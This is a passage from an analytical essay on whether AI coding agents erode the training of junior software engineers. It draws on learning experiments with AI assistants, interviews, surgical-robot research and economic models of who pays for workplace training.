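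Others used Claude mainly for things they didn't know well, so even experts often supervised work outside their expertise. Some Anthropic staff worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude, which is the paradox Allan describes. The respondents weren't anonymous and worked for the company that makes Claude, which might have led them to exaggerate its benefits. They were also using models from mid-2025, so the 20% figure is probably out of date. The security engineer's example is less dated, because a more capable agent can also make its bad ideas more convincing.

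### Tests, AI reviewers and proofs

People may not need to read the code at all. Ankit Jain, who wants to leave code review to layers of automated checks, could cite Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's engineers can't be reading all of their agents' output, yet agent-written code is reversed no more often than code people write. More tests and better AI reviewers might catch most of what human readers now catch, at much lower cost.

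For many faults this is probably right. But adding AI reviewers helps less if they all miss the same things. Suppose ten changes in a thousand contain a serious fault. Eight are the kind an AI reviewer can recognise, like the misplaced key, and each reviewer catches 80% of the ones that reach it. The other two depend on facts nobody has written down, like the shop's rule about late additions.

| AI reviewers | Recognisable faults left | Other faults left | Total |
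|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 2 | 2.06 |

One reviewer removes nearly two-thirds of the faults, while the third removes very few. Giving the reviewers the missing facts would help more than adding more reviewers, but somebody has to realise which facts are missing. Human reviewers also miss things, and a newcomer to the shop wouldn't know the rule either.

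A formal proof offers more than tests because it shows mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers, not just the cases someone chose to test. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. People could then read a page of specification instead of thousands of lines of code, which would greatly reduce the work of supervision.

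A proof can't show that the specification describes what people want. The shop might ask an agent to prove that its code never charges twice for the same order number. The agent could prove this, and the shop would still give away items added to an order later. The right specification would say that the shop charges once for each purchase, including later additions. Any proof would also rest on assumptions about how the payment company treats repeated keys, and somebody would have to check those against what the company does.

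So somebody must still decide what to test or prove, but that person needn't be a software engineer. The shop's manager knows that customers should pay for extra items, but may not know that using the order number as a key raises the question. An agent could learn to ask it, and agents already make some planning decisions. For now, though, noticing such questions is a large part of what an experienced engineer contributes.

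The premise that AI-written software needs skilled supervisors therefore holds best where mistakes are expensive and easy to miss, as with payments. It is much weaker for a chart that one person will view only once. Even where it holds, a firm could need far fewer supervisors than it now has engineers.

### The cases that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem among operators of industrial processes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Removing the easy parts of the work can make the hard parts harder, because the operator comes to them with less recent practice and less sense of what the process has been doing.

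Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Reviewing agents' code could become like this as the agents improve. Frequent faults give a reviewer a reason to read carefully, but someone who has approved 200 good changes in a row may hardly look at the next one and miss a bug that charges customers twice.

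The comparison with a chemical plant is weaker for code review, because a plant operator may have only minutes to act, whereas a reviewer can usually stop, run the program again and ask the agent to explain its changes. The comparison fits better when software fails in use and customers are waiting for a fix. An engineer who has never read the relevant code then has to understand it under pressure, perhaps with help from the agent that introduced the fault.

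Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of early automated plants had usually run them by hand first. The plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators could not learn the same way. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

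## How engineers learn to judge code

The third premise of the pipeline argument is that engineers learn to supervise agents through years of practice that begin in junior jobs. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. A proper test would follow graduates with and without junior jobs for most of a decade. Most experiments on AI and learning last an hour or two, so they can test only parts of the premise.

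### Know-how that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. An engineer who once spent a night refunding customers may feel uneasy about a change to the payment code before working out what is wrong with it. A graduate could memorise a list of common payment faults and still miss one of them in 400 lines of tidy code.

Senior engineers also know plenty that can be written down. For example, one sentence in a document would teach a new colleague or an agent the online shop's rule about items added after payment. The pipeline argument depends more on the ability to notice that something is wrong, because a firm can't save that ability in a document for later.

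*Situated Learning* (Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, 1991) argues that people acquire this sort of know-how by taking part in real work. Newcomers to a trade start with small, low-risk tasks and gradually take on more central ones, a process the book calls "legitimate peripheral participation". It describes apprentice tailors in Liberia who first learned to finish garments, then to sew them, and only later to cut the cloth, where a mistake does the most damage. The Microsoft manager's plan for a newcomer, from simple bugs to new features, follows much the same order.

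Yu and Moon apply this theory to AI. If newcomers learn from small, peripheral tasks, an agent that does those tasks also removes the first stage of their training. But Lave and Wenger describe how people have learned trades, which doesn't rule out other ways of learning them.

### Difficulties that help

Psychologists have found that people often don't learn most in the conditions where they perform best during practice. Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down at first but help them remember and apply what they learned. For example, testing yourself on a chapter feels harder than rereading it but usually works better.

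In Manu Kapur's studies of what he calls "productive failure", students who tried and failed to solve an unfamiliar problem before a teacher explained it understood the idea better than students who had the explanation first. Students seem to learn from the failed attempts which features of the problem matter.

Even good AI help may hinder learning, because a junior who gets a correct fix in ten seconds never forms the wrong theories that would have made the right one memorable. But difficulty doesn't always help. An hour spent looking for a missing bracket probably teaches little about designing software, and a beginner who is completely stuck may learn nothing.

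### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help makes programmers learn less. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes in total to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and to write code that fetches records and handles missing ones.

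Shen and Tamkin randomly chose half the participants to have access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All participants could search the web. Afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code so that syntax errors, which AI or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less.

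The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which fits the score of roughly 65% without AI in Anthropic's chart. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, but all of them completed both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time.

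Debugging may have suffered most because the AI group had less of it to do. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical AI user ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it worked. Shen and Tamkin also saw participants struggle without learning anything useful. In a pilot, people without AI spent so much time on ordinary Python syntax that only 60% finished, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study.

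Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
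| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. The top half did about as well as people without AI, but this doesn't show that asking for explanations cancels the harm, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been stronger programmers to begin with. A fairer comparison would be with the better half of the group without AI, who presumably also scored above 65%.

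Only four of the study's 52 participants had one to three years of coding experience, and more than half had at least seven, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior". The study is therefore weaker evidence about juniors than its publicity implies. Participants with AI scored lower than those without it at every level of experience, so AI help seems to reduce what programmers in general learn about an unfamiliar tool. A senior engineer who directs agents through unfamiliar code may have the same problem.

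The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat $150, and the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. They took the quiz straight afterwards, and their jobs didn't depend on understanding Trio later.

### Agents, and tests after a delay

Shen and Tamkin studied an assistant that answered questions in a chat window, and they expected agents to harm learning more because agents need less from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the game themselves.

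People who used the agent built more accurate games in less time but understood them much less well. They did worse on questions about which functions their code contained and what particular parts of it did. With the agent, beginners submitted games as accurate as those of more skilled students, so an employer who judged juniors only by the code they submitted could easily miss their lack of understanding.

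The agent's users supervised it on a small scale, writing instructions and accepting or rejecting the changes it proposed. Those who reviewed the changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted changes without looking averaged 62%. Even the careful reviewers did worse than the average chatbot user. Reviewing code may therefore be a poor way to learn to understand it, at least for people who do nothing else.

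The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, and this time they all used the limited chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. The agent's users understood their code less well, but the code was better to build on, which made up for it. The experiment doesn't show that agents stop people from becoming good engineers, because neither group worked without AI and understanding one's own game is different from learning a lasting skill.

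Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three small C programming tasks to do with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks, and web search users scored 69%. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, ChatGPT users scored 41% and web search users 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less in the first place.

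The harm is harder to find over longer periods. *It's Complicated* (2026) mentions an earlier controlled study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Those with an AI code generator did better during practice. The two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly on tests taken without the generator, either straight afterwards or a week later.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, three of which lasted more than ten weeks. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, but the margin of error runs from 0.18 lower to 0.47 higher, so the true effect could be a modest harm, zero or a fairly large benefit. In three of the ten studies, the AI group could also use AI in the exam, so the result probably overstates how much AI helps students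 learn.

Course grades don't show clearly how AI use affects learning either. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports that grades stayed stable while students' use of AI changed a great deal, but students could resubmit each assignment until it passed its tests. One student Yu and Moon interviewed got the same grade in two similar courses, one done with ChatGPT and one without, but felt that the first had mostly taught them to use ChatGPT.

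These experiments give good evidence that people who let AI do a task learn less from that task, but much weaker evidence about what happens to someone who works with AI for years. None of them followed working engineers for months, and a junior who understands little of the AI's code at first may have to learn it later when it breaks.

### What seniors and newcomers report

Interviews can cover parts of working life that an hour-long experiment misses. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers and eight people they call juniors, all in South Korea. The juniors were students or recent graduates who had not started work, so they could describe how AI had changed university but not how it had changed a first job.

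Most of the seniors said they used to give bug fixes, routine coding and documentation to juniors, and now do this work themselves with AI. The founder who had let many of his juniors go had learned the trade through such work himself, as a part-time developer who wrote what he was told to write and debugged every day.

Both groups thought that people learn judgement from mistakes. One senior said that seniors are senior because they know how work should not be done. A student said, "I don't know what not to do," having seen only the good examples that AI produces.

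One senior engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI as an extra. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at big firms reserve tasks for juniors, while a start-up gives each task to whoever or whatever does it most cheaply. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to confirm this.

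For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil who had four months to about two years of experience. Most said they decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result, and that deadlines and difficulty mattered less. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." They were happy to let AI write standard web pages and tests, but more reluctant to let it handle a client's business rules.

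Two of the 13 described breaking this rule. One let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client found the mistake, and the team had to undo operations. This developer's team set deadlines that assumed the use of AI, which suggests that pressure can easily lead people to drop a sensible habit.

Using AI only for work one can check protects the product, but engineers still have to learn how to check it. If juniors used to learn this by writing the routine code they now delegate, they may use AI carefully but barely expand the range of work they can check. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the "formative paradox". Several of their interviewees tried to avoid it by refusing to submit code they didn't understand, or by practising without AI in their own time.

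Samples this small can show that something happens and suggest how, but they can't show how common it is. If five out of six randomly chosen seniors said AI had taken over their juniors' tasks, the true share among all seniors could still be as low as about 42%. The people in these samples weren't randomly chosen, since both teams recruited largely through personal contacts. The senior at the large company is still useful evidence, because one counterexample is enough to show that AI doesn't have to take juniors' work away.

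Self-reports may also be wrong. Nearly all the Brazilian developers thought that AI makes programmers dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves.

### Trainee surgeons and robots

Surgery offers the closest documented parallel to what the Korean seniors describe. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane, whose work Yu and Moon cite, compared traditional and robotic operations at American teaching hospitals. In a traditional operation, the surgeon needs help, so a trainee holds tissue, stitches and gradually takes on harder parts. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console while the trainee mostly watches.

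The hospitals still had trainees and still approved of learning by taking part, but the trainees had much less to take part in. Only a minority became competent with the robot, and they learned largely outside the approved methods. They specialised in robotics early, at the expense of broader training, and rehearsed with simulators and videos. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, which hospital rules were meant to prevent.

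A senior engineer with a coding agent is in a similar position to the surgeon at the console. Including the learner used to be the easiest way to get the work done, but now it slows the work down, so training can stop without anyone deciding to end it.

The comparison with surgical training is too pessimistic in one respect. A junior engineer can copy a whole system, break it and repair it at almost no cost, which a trainee surgeon can't do with a patient. But a copy has no customers, so engineers who practise on it won't encounter the odd requests and forgotten agreements that make real systems hard to judge.

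### The case that AI speeds up learning

AI can also tutor junior engineers. They can ask it about the code on their screen at any hour, and repeat the same question five times without embarrassment. One of the Brazilian interns called it "a tutor that's there for you".

The best evidence for this comes from outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

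This looks like the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes also tested students on facts and concepts, not on finding bugs. In both studies, people who had AI explain things did better than those who had it do the work, although participants chose how to use it.

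Research on other subjects fits this pattern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that school mathematics students who practised with unrestricted AI did worse once they no longer had it, but that a version designed to tutor them largely avoided this harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) mentions trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

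Whether AI works as a tutor on the job may therefore depend on how juniors use the time it saves. A student with 35 minutes to fill can spend the saved time reading, but a junior with a queue of tickets will probably start the next ticket.

The evidence from workplaces is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study suggesting that customer-support staff learned from AI's suggestions. They also cite an experiment in which senior patent lawyers got better at working without AI after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones didn't. If the lawyers' result holds in software, people may learn more from AI when they can already judge its answers.

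A human mentor may also find it harder to see what a junior doesn't understand. Most of the developers Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed had stopped asking seniors how to write something and now asked about design or the company's rules. This saves the seniors time and improves their conversations, but mentors used to learn from the simpler questions where a junior was confused.

Another argument is that AI lets juniors complete more projects a year, so they could learn less from each one and still learn more overall. Shen and Tamkin's scores, rounded to 50% with AI and 65% without, give a rough idea of how much faster juniors would have to work. If people knew nothing about Trio beforehand, the AI users learned 50/65 as much per task and would need 1.3 times as many tasks to catch up. But many had used a similar library, and might have scored 30% without doing the tasks at all. In that case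 they would need

(65 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 1.75

times as many. The participants saved only about two minutes out of 25, far too little for either. Today's agents could easily save that much time on routine work. The trouble is that a more capable agent also leaves less for the junior to work out, and if a task teaches nothing, doing ten times as many doesn't help.

Optimists also point to assembly language, which corresponds closely to the instructions a processor runs. Programmers once had to write it, but then compilers began to translate more readable languages into those instructions, and later generations did well without learning assembly. Perhaps today's juniors can likewise skip learning ordinary code and learn to write specifications instead.

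The comparison works only if agents become as dependable as compilers. A compiler follows fixed rules to translate a program whose meaning is already precise, so programmers rarely check its output. An agent has to guess what a vague request means, as it did with the shop's order numbers. If agents become reliable enough that nobody needs to read their code, juniors won't need to learn to read it, and the industry won't need people to supervise it either. As long as agents need correcting, someone has to understand the code they write. Judging by the history of compilers, the industry might need only a few such people, since a few specialists still read assembly for everyone else.

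### Writing code, struggling with problems and holding a job

The premise that supervisors must start as juniors combines three claims: juniors must write code by hand, struggle with real problems, and hold a paid job.

The evidence that juniors must write code by hand is mixed. Balepur and colleagues found that people understood code better when they wrote most of it, and even careful reviewers didn't understand it as well. However, the highest-scoring AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study were two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it closely. Two people are weak evidence, but participants in the same study who retyped the assistant's code by hand also learned no more than those who pasted it. Writing seems to help when it makes people think about how the program works. Some writing is probably worth keeping in any junior's training, though nobody has shown how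 much.

The evidence is strongest for struggling with problems. Research on the psychology of learning, the debugging scores and the poor results of people who handed their work to the assistant all support it. But the struggle has to be about understanding, since the people who went back and forth with the assistant over their bugs took the longest of any group and learned the least. The case for *real* problems is weaker because the experiments used exercises. It depends on Lave and Wenger's work, the evidence from surgeons and what senior engineers say about their own careers. It is still plausible, because exercises rarely include an undocumented rule or a decision that causes trouble two years later.

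The claim that juniors must hold a paid job has the least support. None of these studies compares people who learned in a job with people who learned the same things elsewhere. Open-source projects, which anyone can contribute to, also have real users, old code and experienced reviewers. But a job has advantages that are hard to match. It pays people while they practise, and few could afford to spend seven years learning to be a senior engineer without a salary. It also gives them access to systems that a firm would never show to outsiders, and keeps them around long enough to see what problems their own mistakes cause.

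Majors's estimate of seven years is also uncertain. It comes from experience in an industry where people wrote nearly all the code, and no experiment has tested whether good training with agents could shorten that time. A six-month course could probably teach a graduate to write clear specifications and question an agent's answers, but it is much less likely to teach them to recognise faults that appear only after a system has been running for a year.

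A junior job doesn't guarantee that anyone learns. The surgical trainees Beane studied had jobs, expert colleagues and a place in the operating theatre, but most of them didn't learn to use the robot well. If a software firm expects its juniors to deliver at an AI agent's speed, it could employ them for seven years without any of them learning to supervise agents.

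## Why firms may train too few engineers

An engineer who learns to judge code at one firm can use that ability at almost any other. The fourth premise of the pipeline argument, that firms left to themselves will train too few people, rests largely on this fact. As Acemoglu and Pischke recount in *Beyond Becker* (1999), Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms have too little reason to invest in workers' skills because workers can quit and use those skills elsewhere. Economists call it poaching when a rival firm lures them away.

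### Who pays for general training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, argued that poaching need not reduce training. His argument depends on the distinction between general and specific training. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms, as when a junior engineer learns to find a race condition. Specific training makes a worker more productive mainly at the firm that provides it, as when someone at the online shop learns why customers can add items after paying.

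In a competitive market, firms bid for a trained engineer until the engineer's pay equals what they produce. If the training was general, the firm that provided it has no profit left to recover its costs from, so it won't pay for the training. But the engineer keeps the whole benefit and therefore has good reason to pay. They can do so by accepting a lower wage while they learn:

W₀ = MP₀ − C

Here W₀ is the trainee's wage, MP₀ is what they could produce if they spent all their time working, and C is the full cost of the training, including the value of the work they miss while learning. A junior who could produce $100,000 a year and whose training costs $40,000 would earn $60,000.

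If trainees pay for their own training, a firm loses nothing when a rival later hires them. Becker contrasts skills with inventions, which competitors can copy unless the inventor has a patent or keeps them secret. Nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it, so a trained worker can always charge for it.

The American armed forces paid much of the cost of training pilots and then paid them less than civilian employers would, the opposite of the policy Becker's theory implies. They had plenty of recruits for skilled jobs but had trouble keeping them. Well over 90% of commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the forces.

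With specific training, by contrast, a firm that pays loses its investment if the worker quits, and a worker who pays loses theirs if the firm fires them. Becker expected the two to share the cost, with the firm paying trained workers somewhat more than other employers would so that they stay.

Most of what a future supervisor of coding agents has to learn is general, meaning that it is also useful at other firms. If Becker is right, a shortage of junior jobs arises because juniors are unwilling or unable to pay for their training, and poaching contributes little to it.

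### Why firms sometimes pay anyway

Firms do pay for general training, contrary to Becker's theory. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end in an outside exam. In 1991, an apprentice cost a German firm about 30,000 marks a year on average and did work worth about 12,000, for a net cost of about 18,000. A far more cautious estimate leaves out the time of part-time trainers, assumes that skilled workers produce twice what they earn, and values apprentices' work in proportion. By that estimate, the average firm made money from its apprentices, but firms with 500 or more employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each one.

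Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that trained workers often produce more than they earn, and that training widens the gap. Suppose an untrained engineer produces $100,000 a year and earns $100,000, while a trained one produces $200,000 and earns $150,000. The firm makes $50,000 a year from the trained engineer and nothing from the untrained one, so it may be willing to pay for training. In general, it will train someone up to the level τ at which

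c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ)

The left side is the cost of a little more training. The right side is how much that training adds to the worker's output, f, minus how much it adds to their wage, w. A gap between output and wage gives the firm a reason to pay for training only if training widens the gap. If every engineer produced $50,000 more than they earned, trained or not, the firm would gain nothing by training them.

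The gap between what engineers produce and what they are paid can grow with training for several reasons. Changing jobs takes time and effort, so an employer can keep part of what a skilled worker produces. Rival firms may not know how much someone has learned, which seems likely in software, where much of an engineer's best work is in private code. General skills are also worth more to someone who knows the firm's systems. An engineer who is good at tracing faults will trace them faster in code they have worked on for three years, and loses that advantage by leaving.

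Surveys of American employers support this explanation. Employers reported that training raised productivity about ten times as much as it raised wages, and that the training would also be useful at other firms. The productivity ratings were subjective, so the tenfold difference is only a rough estimate.

### How long a firm waits to recover its costs

AI could change a firm's decision about whether to train junior engineers. Suppose a trainee costs $150,000 a year for two years, including pay and the time of the senior engineers who teach them, and then earns the firm $50,000 a year more than their pay. The trainee also does routine work during those two years, but an AI agent could make that work almost worthless to the firm.

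| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of two years' training | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Value of the trainee's routine work | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost left to recover | $80,000 | $280,000 |
| Time to recover it after training | 1.6 years | 5.6 years |

The training costs no more than it did before, but the firm now breaks even 7.6 years after hiring a junior engineer, up from 3.6.

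Many engineers would leave before then. In January 2024, American workers aged 25 to 34 had been with their employer for a median of 2.7 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure covers all occupations and counts only time worked so far, so it is a rough guide to how long a newly trained engineer will stay.

Since some people leave early and others stay for decades, the average stay matters more to a firm than the median. If a fifth of trained engineers leave each year, they stay for five years on average and yield $250,000 each. Leaving aside interest and anyone who quits during training, the firm makes $170,000 per trainee before the agent and loses $30,000 with it. Training would break even again if the yield rose from $50,000 a year to $56,000.

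But the firm can instead hire an engineer someone else has trained. If that engineer yields the same $50,000 a year, the firm avoids the $280,000 and pays only for recruitment. It may therefore prefer poaching even when training would be profitable, as long as there are trained engineers to poach.

### Routine work as payment for training

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models training as an exchange in which a senior teaches a novice in return for routine work. The novice has no savings and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they do work worth more than their wage. The senior teaches slowly, because a novice who learned everything in the first month could leave before doing enough work in return.

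AI can undermine this bargain by doing simple work almost for free, so novices have to know more before anyone will pay for their work. Rayo says in Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, so seniors have more knowledge to sell to novices.

AI's effect on training depends on a ratio, which Garicano and Rayo first defined as the value of what a trained graduate produces with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. A revised version of *Training in the Age of AI* instead divides by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.718, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter because the senior has less knowledge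 left to sell, and further advances in AI could make training collapse.

A stripped-down version of the model explains where e comes from. Suppose the novice earns nothing during training and will eventually produce Y a year. Let r be the rate at which both people discount future money. The novice will stay only if finishing the training is worth at least as much as leaving with what they already know. The senior earns most by teaching just fast enough to meet that condition, which means the novice's output grows at the rate r. If the training takes T years, the novice's work during it is worth this much to the senior at the outset:

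T × Y × e^(−rT)

A longer training period T gives the senior more years of the novice's work, but the novice starts at a lower level. The senior's total is highest when T is 1/r, and the novice then starts out producing Y/e. If AI can do only work below that level, the senior loses nothing, because the novice would never have done that work. If AI can do more, the novice has to start at a higher level, which leaves less to teach.

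The table applies this version to an invented engineer who would produce $300,000 a year when fully trained.

| AI's output alone | Trained engineer's output | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| $150,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 69% of before | 94% of before |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 18% of before | 41% of before |
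| $250,000 | $750,000 | 3.0 | unchanged | 250% of before |

Falling slightly below e does little harm. Serious harm is possible when AI can do nearly everything a trained engineer can, because the senior's gain may then no longer cover the cost of taking someone on. The last row shows a more hopeful case, in which AI is just as capable but makes experts far more productive.

A balance sheet doesn't show the ratio for software. A firm would have to separate what its senior engineers add from what the agents would have produced without them, which is difficult because both work on the same code. The break-even example gives an idea of how much more valuable expertise would have to become. For the firm to recover its costs in 1.6 years again, a trained engineer would have to bring in $175,000 a year more than their pay, instead of $50,000.

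Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that losing the routine work also makes poaching a bigger threat. Firms used to accept that some trainees would leave, because they had already done useful work. He quotes a newspaper report about a technology executive whose company had stopped hiring engineers below mid-level, a grade that usually takes three to seven years to reach. The company still needs engineers with several years of experience, and now depends on other firms to train them.

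### Learning from the best seniors

Automation could slow the spread of expertise even if no junior loses a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which novices become as skilled as the expert they work for. Experts need novices for routine tasks, so an expert with several novices passes the same know-how to all of them. Over generations, the best experts' methods spread and output grows.

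Suppose an excellent senior engineer has five juniors, and an agent takes over the work of two. Those two find jobs with a mediocre senior who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. Output rises at once, since the agent is productive and the second senior now has a team. The number of junior jobs stays the same. But only three people learn from the excellent senior instead of five, and the other two will later pass on worse habits to their own juniors.

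This needn't happen if agents also save the senior time. If the excellent senior can now run two projects with three juniors on each, six juniors learn from that senior instead of five. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI better fits a loss of good training places. But that evidence consists of weak employment for young workers and anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms, with no data tracking whom individual workers learned from.

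In Ide's model, novices would pay more to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no savings and wages can't fall below zero. They can't borrow either, because a bank can't repossess what somebody has learned. The best experts therefore ignore part of the value of the places they remove, and automation can leave society worse off.

The assumption about wages fits software less well than banking or law, where juniors accept very long hours for the chance to work with leading people. Big technology companies pay new graduates well, so their wages could fall a long way before reaching zero. But the idea that juniors learn more from better colleagues has some support in software. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and a later return to the office to compare engineers at a large American firm. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues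 got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away for better jobs.

### Whether the market would correct itself

If firms train too few engineers, seniors will become scarce and their pay will rise, which should make training worthwhile again. But engineers can take general skills to other firms, so much of the gain goes to them rather than to the firm that trained them. If a trained engineer's output and pay both rise by $40,000, the firm in the break-even example still makes $50,000 a year and takes 5.6 years to break even. The firm does better if it keeps a fixed share of the engineer's output. With a quarter share, a 20% rise in the value of that output, from $200,000 to $240,000, would increase the firm's share from $50,000 to $60,000 and shorten the wait to about 4.7 years.

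Higher senior pay should also attract graduates and make them willing to put up with more to get trained, but they receive it only years later. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) describe an economy where automating junior tasks raises senior pay but still reduces the number of people who train. If automation is only slightly cheaper than the juniors it replaces, it lowers junior pay by about as much as it raises senior pay. A junior who loses $10,000 this year and gains $10,000 in ten years is worse off, because at 5% interest the later sum is worth only about $6,100 today. Some people therefore choose other careers.

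Asriyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in American industries that adopted robots. Where robots mainly did junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged and pay rose more steeply with age. Coding agents may have a different effect, because in the model large cost savings outweigh the loss of experienced workers. An agent that did $100,000 of a junior's work for $10,000 would save 90% of the cost.

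Rising pay has a harder time correcting a shortage of senior engineers because they take so long to train. If Majors is right that it takes seven years, a firm that starts training when senior pay jumps will have no new seniors until seven years later. To have them in time, the firm would have to foresee the rise and believe that agents won't have removed the need for senior engineers by then.

Large firms have a stronger incentive to train than small ones. They have more jobs to promote people into, and their engineers' knowledge of big private systems is of no use to other employers. The German figures fit this, since large firms bore the highest training costs. According to IMD, a business school in Switzerland, IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026 and has warned that cutting junior intake now risks a shortage of experienced managers within a few years.

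IBM seems to be an exception, though. The large technology companies that SignalFire tracks have cut new-graduate hiring steeply, so being large is evidently not enough to make a firm train engineers. AI may even make it harder for these companies to retain the engineers they keep. An agent that can explain a company's code to a newcomer makes it easier to replace an engineer who knows the code well, and easier for that engineer to become useful at a rival. Skills that used to be partly specific to one company would become more general, and firms would have less reason to pay to teach them.

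Juniors could also accept lower pay, as Becker expected. Econlib (2013) describes an economics exam that asked students to explain why firms have an incentive to teach general skills. The typical answer was that firms can pay trainees less than the market wage, or nothing, as with interns.

In the break-even example, the firm loses $30,000 per trainee if engineers stay five years on average. A pay cut of $15,000 a year during the two years of training would cover that loss. Median early-career pay for computer science graduates is $87,000, so many could afford the cut. Restoring the old 1.6-year wait would take a cut of $100,000 a year, which graduates could not accept because it exceeds their median pay.

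A bigger difficulty is that juniors can't easily check whether they will get the training they accept lower wages for. A firm could promise to train someone, pay them a trainee's wage and then have them approve an agent's pull requests all day. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that mentoring and advice are hard to specify in a contract and that outsiders can't see whether a firm provides them. Some firms that broke the promise would be hurt by a bad reputation, but a graduate may need years to discover how little they learned. Most of the studies that Acemoglu and Pischke cite found that workers in training programmes didn't earn less than others, so employers may not often use lower wages to fund training, even where they could.

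### Market failure and harm to graduates

A fall in junior hiring can hurt graduates without making the economy as a whole worse off. A market failure means that people miss an opportunity whose total benefits exceed its total costs. If training an engineer costs $280,000 and would add at most $200,000 to everyone's combined income, not training them is efficient. The graduate still loses a career they had prepared for. That loss is a reason to help them, but not by paying for training that costs more than it adds to incomes.

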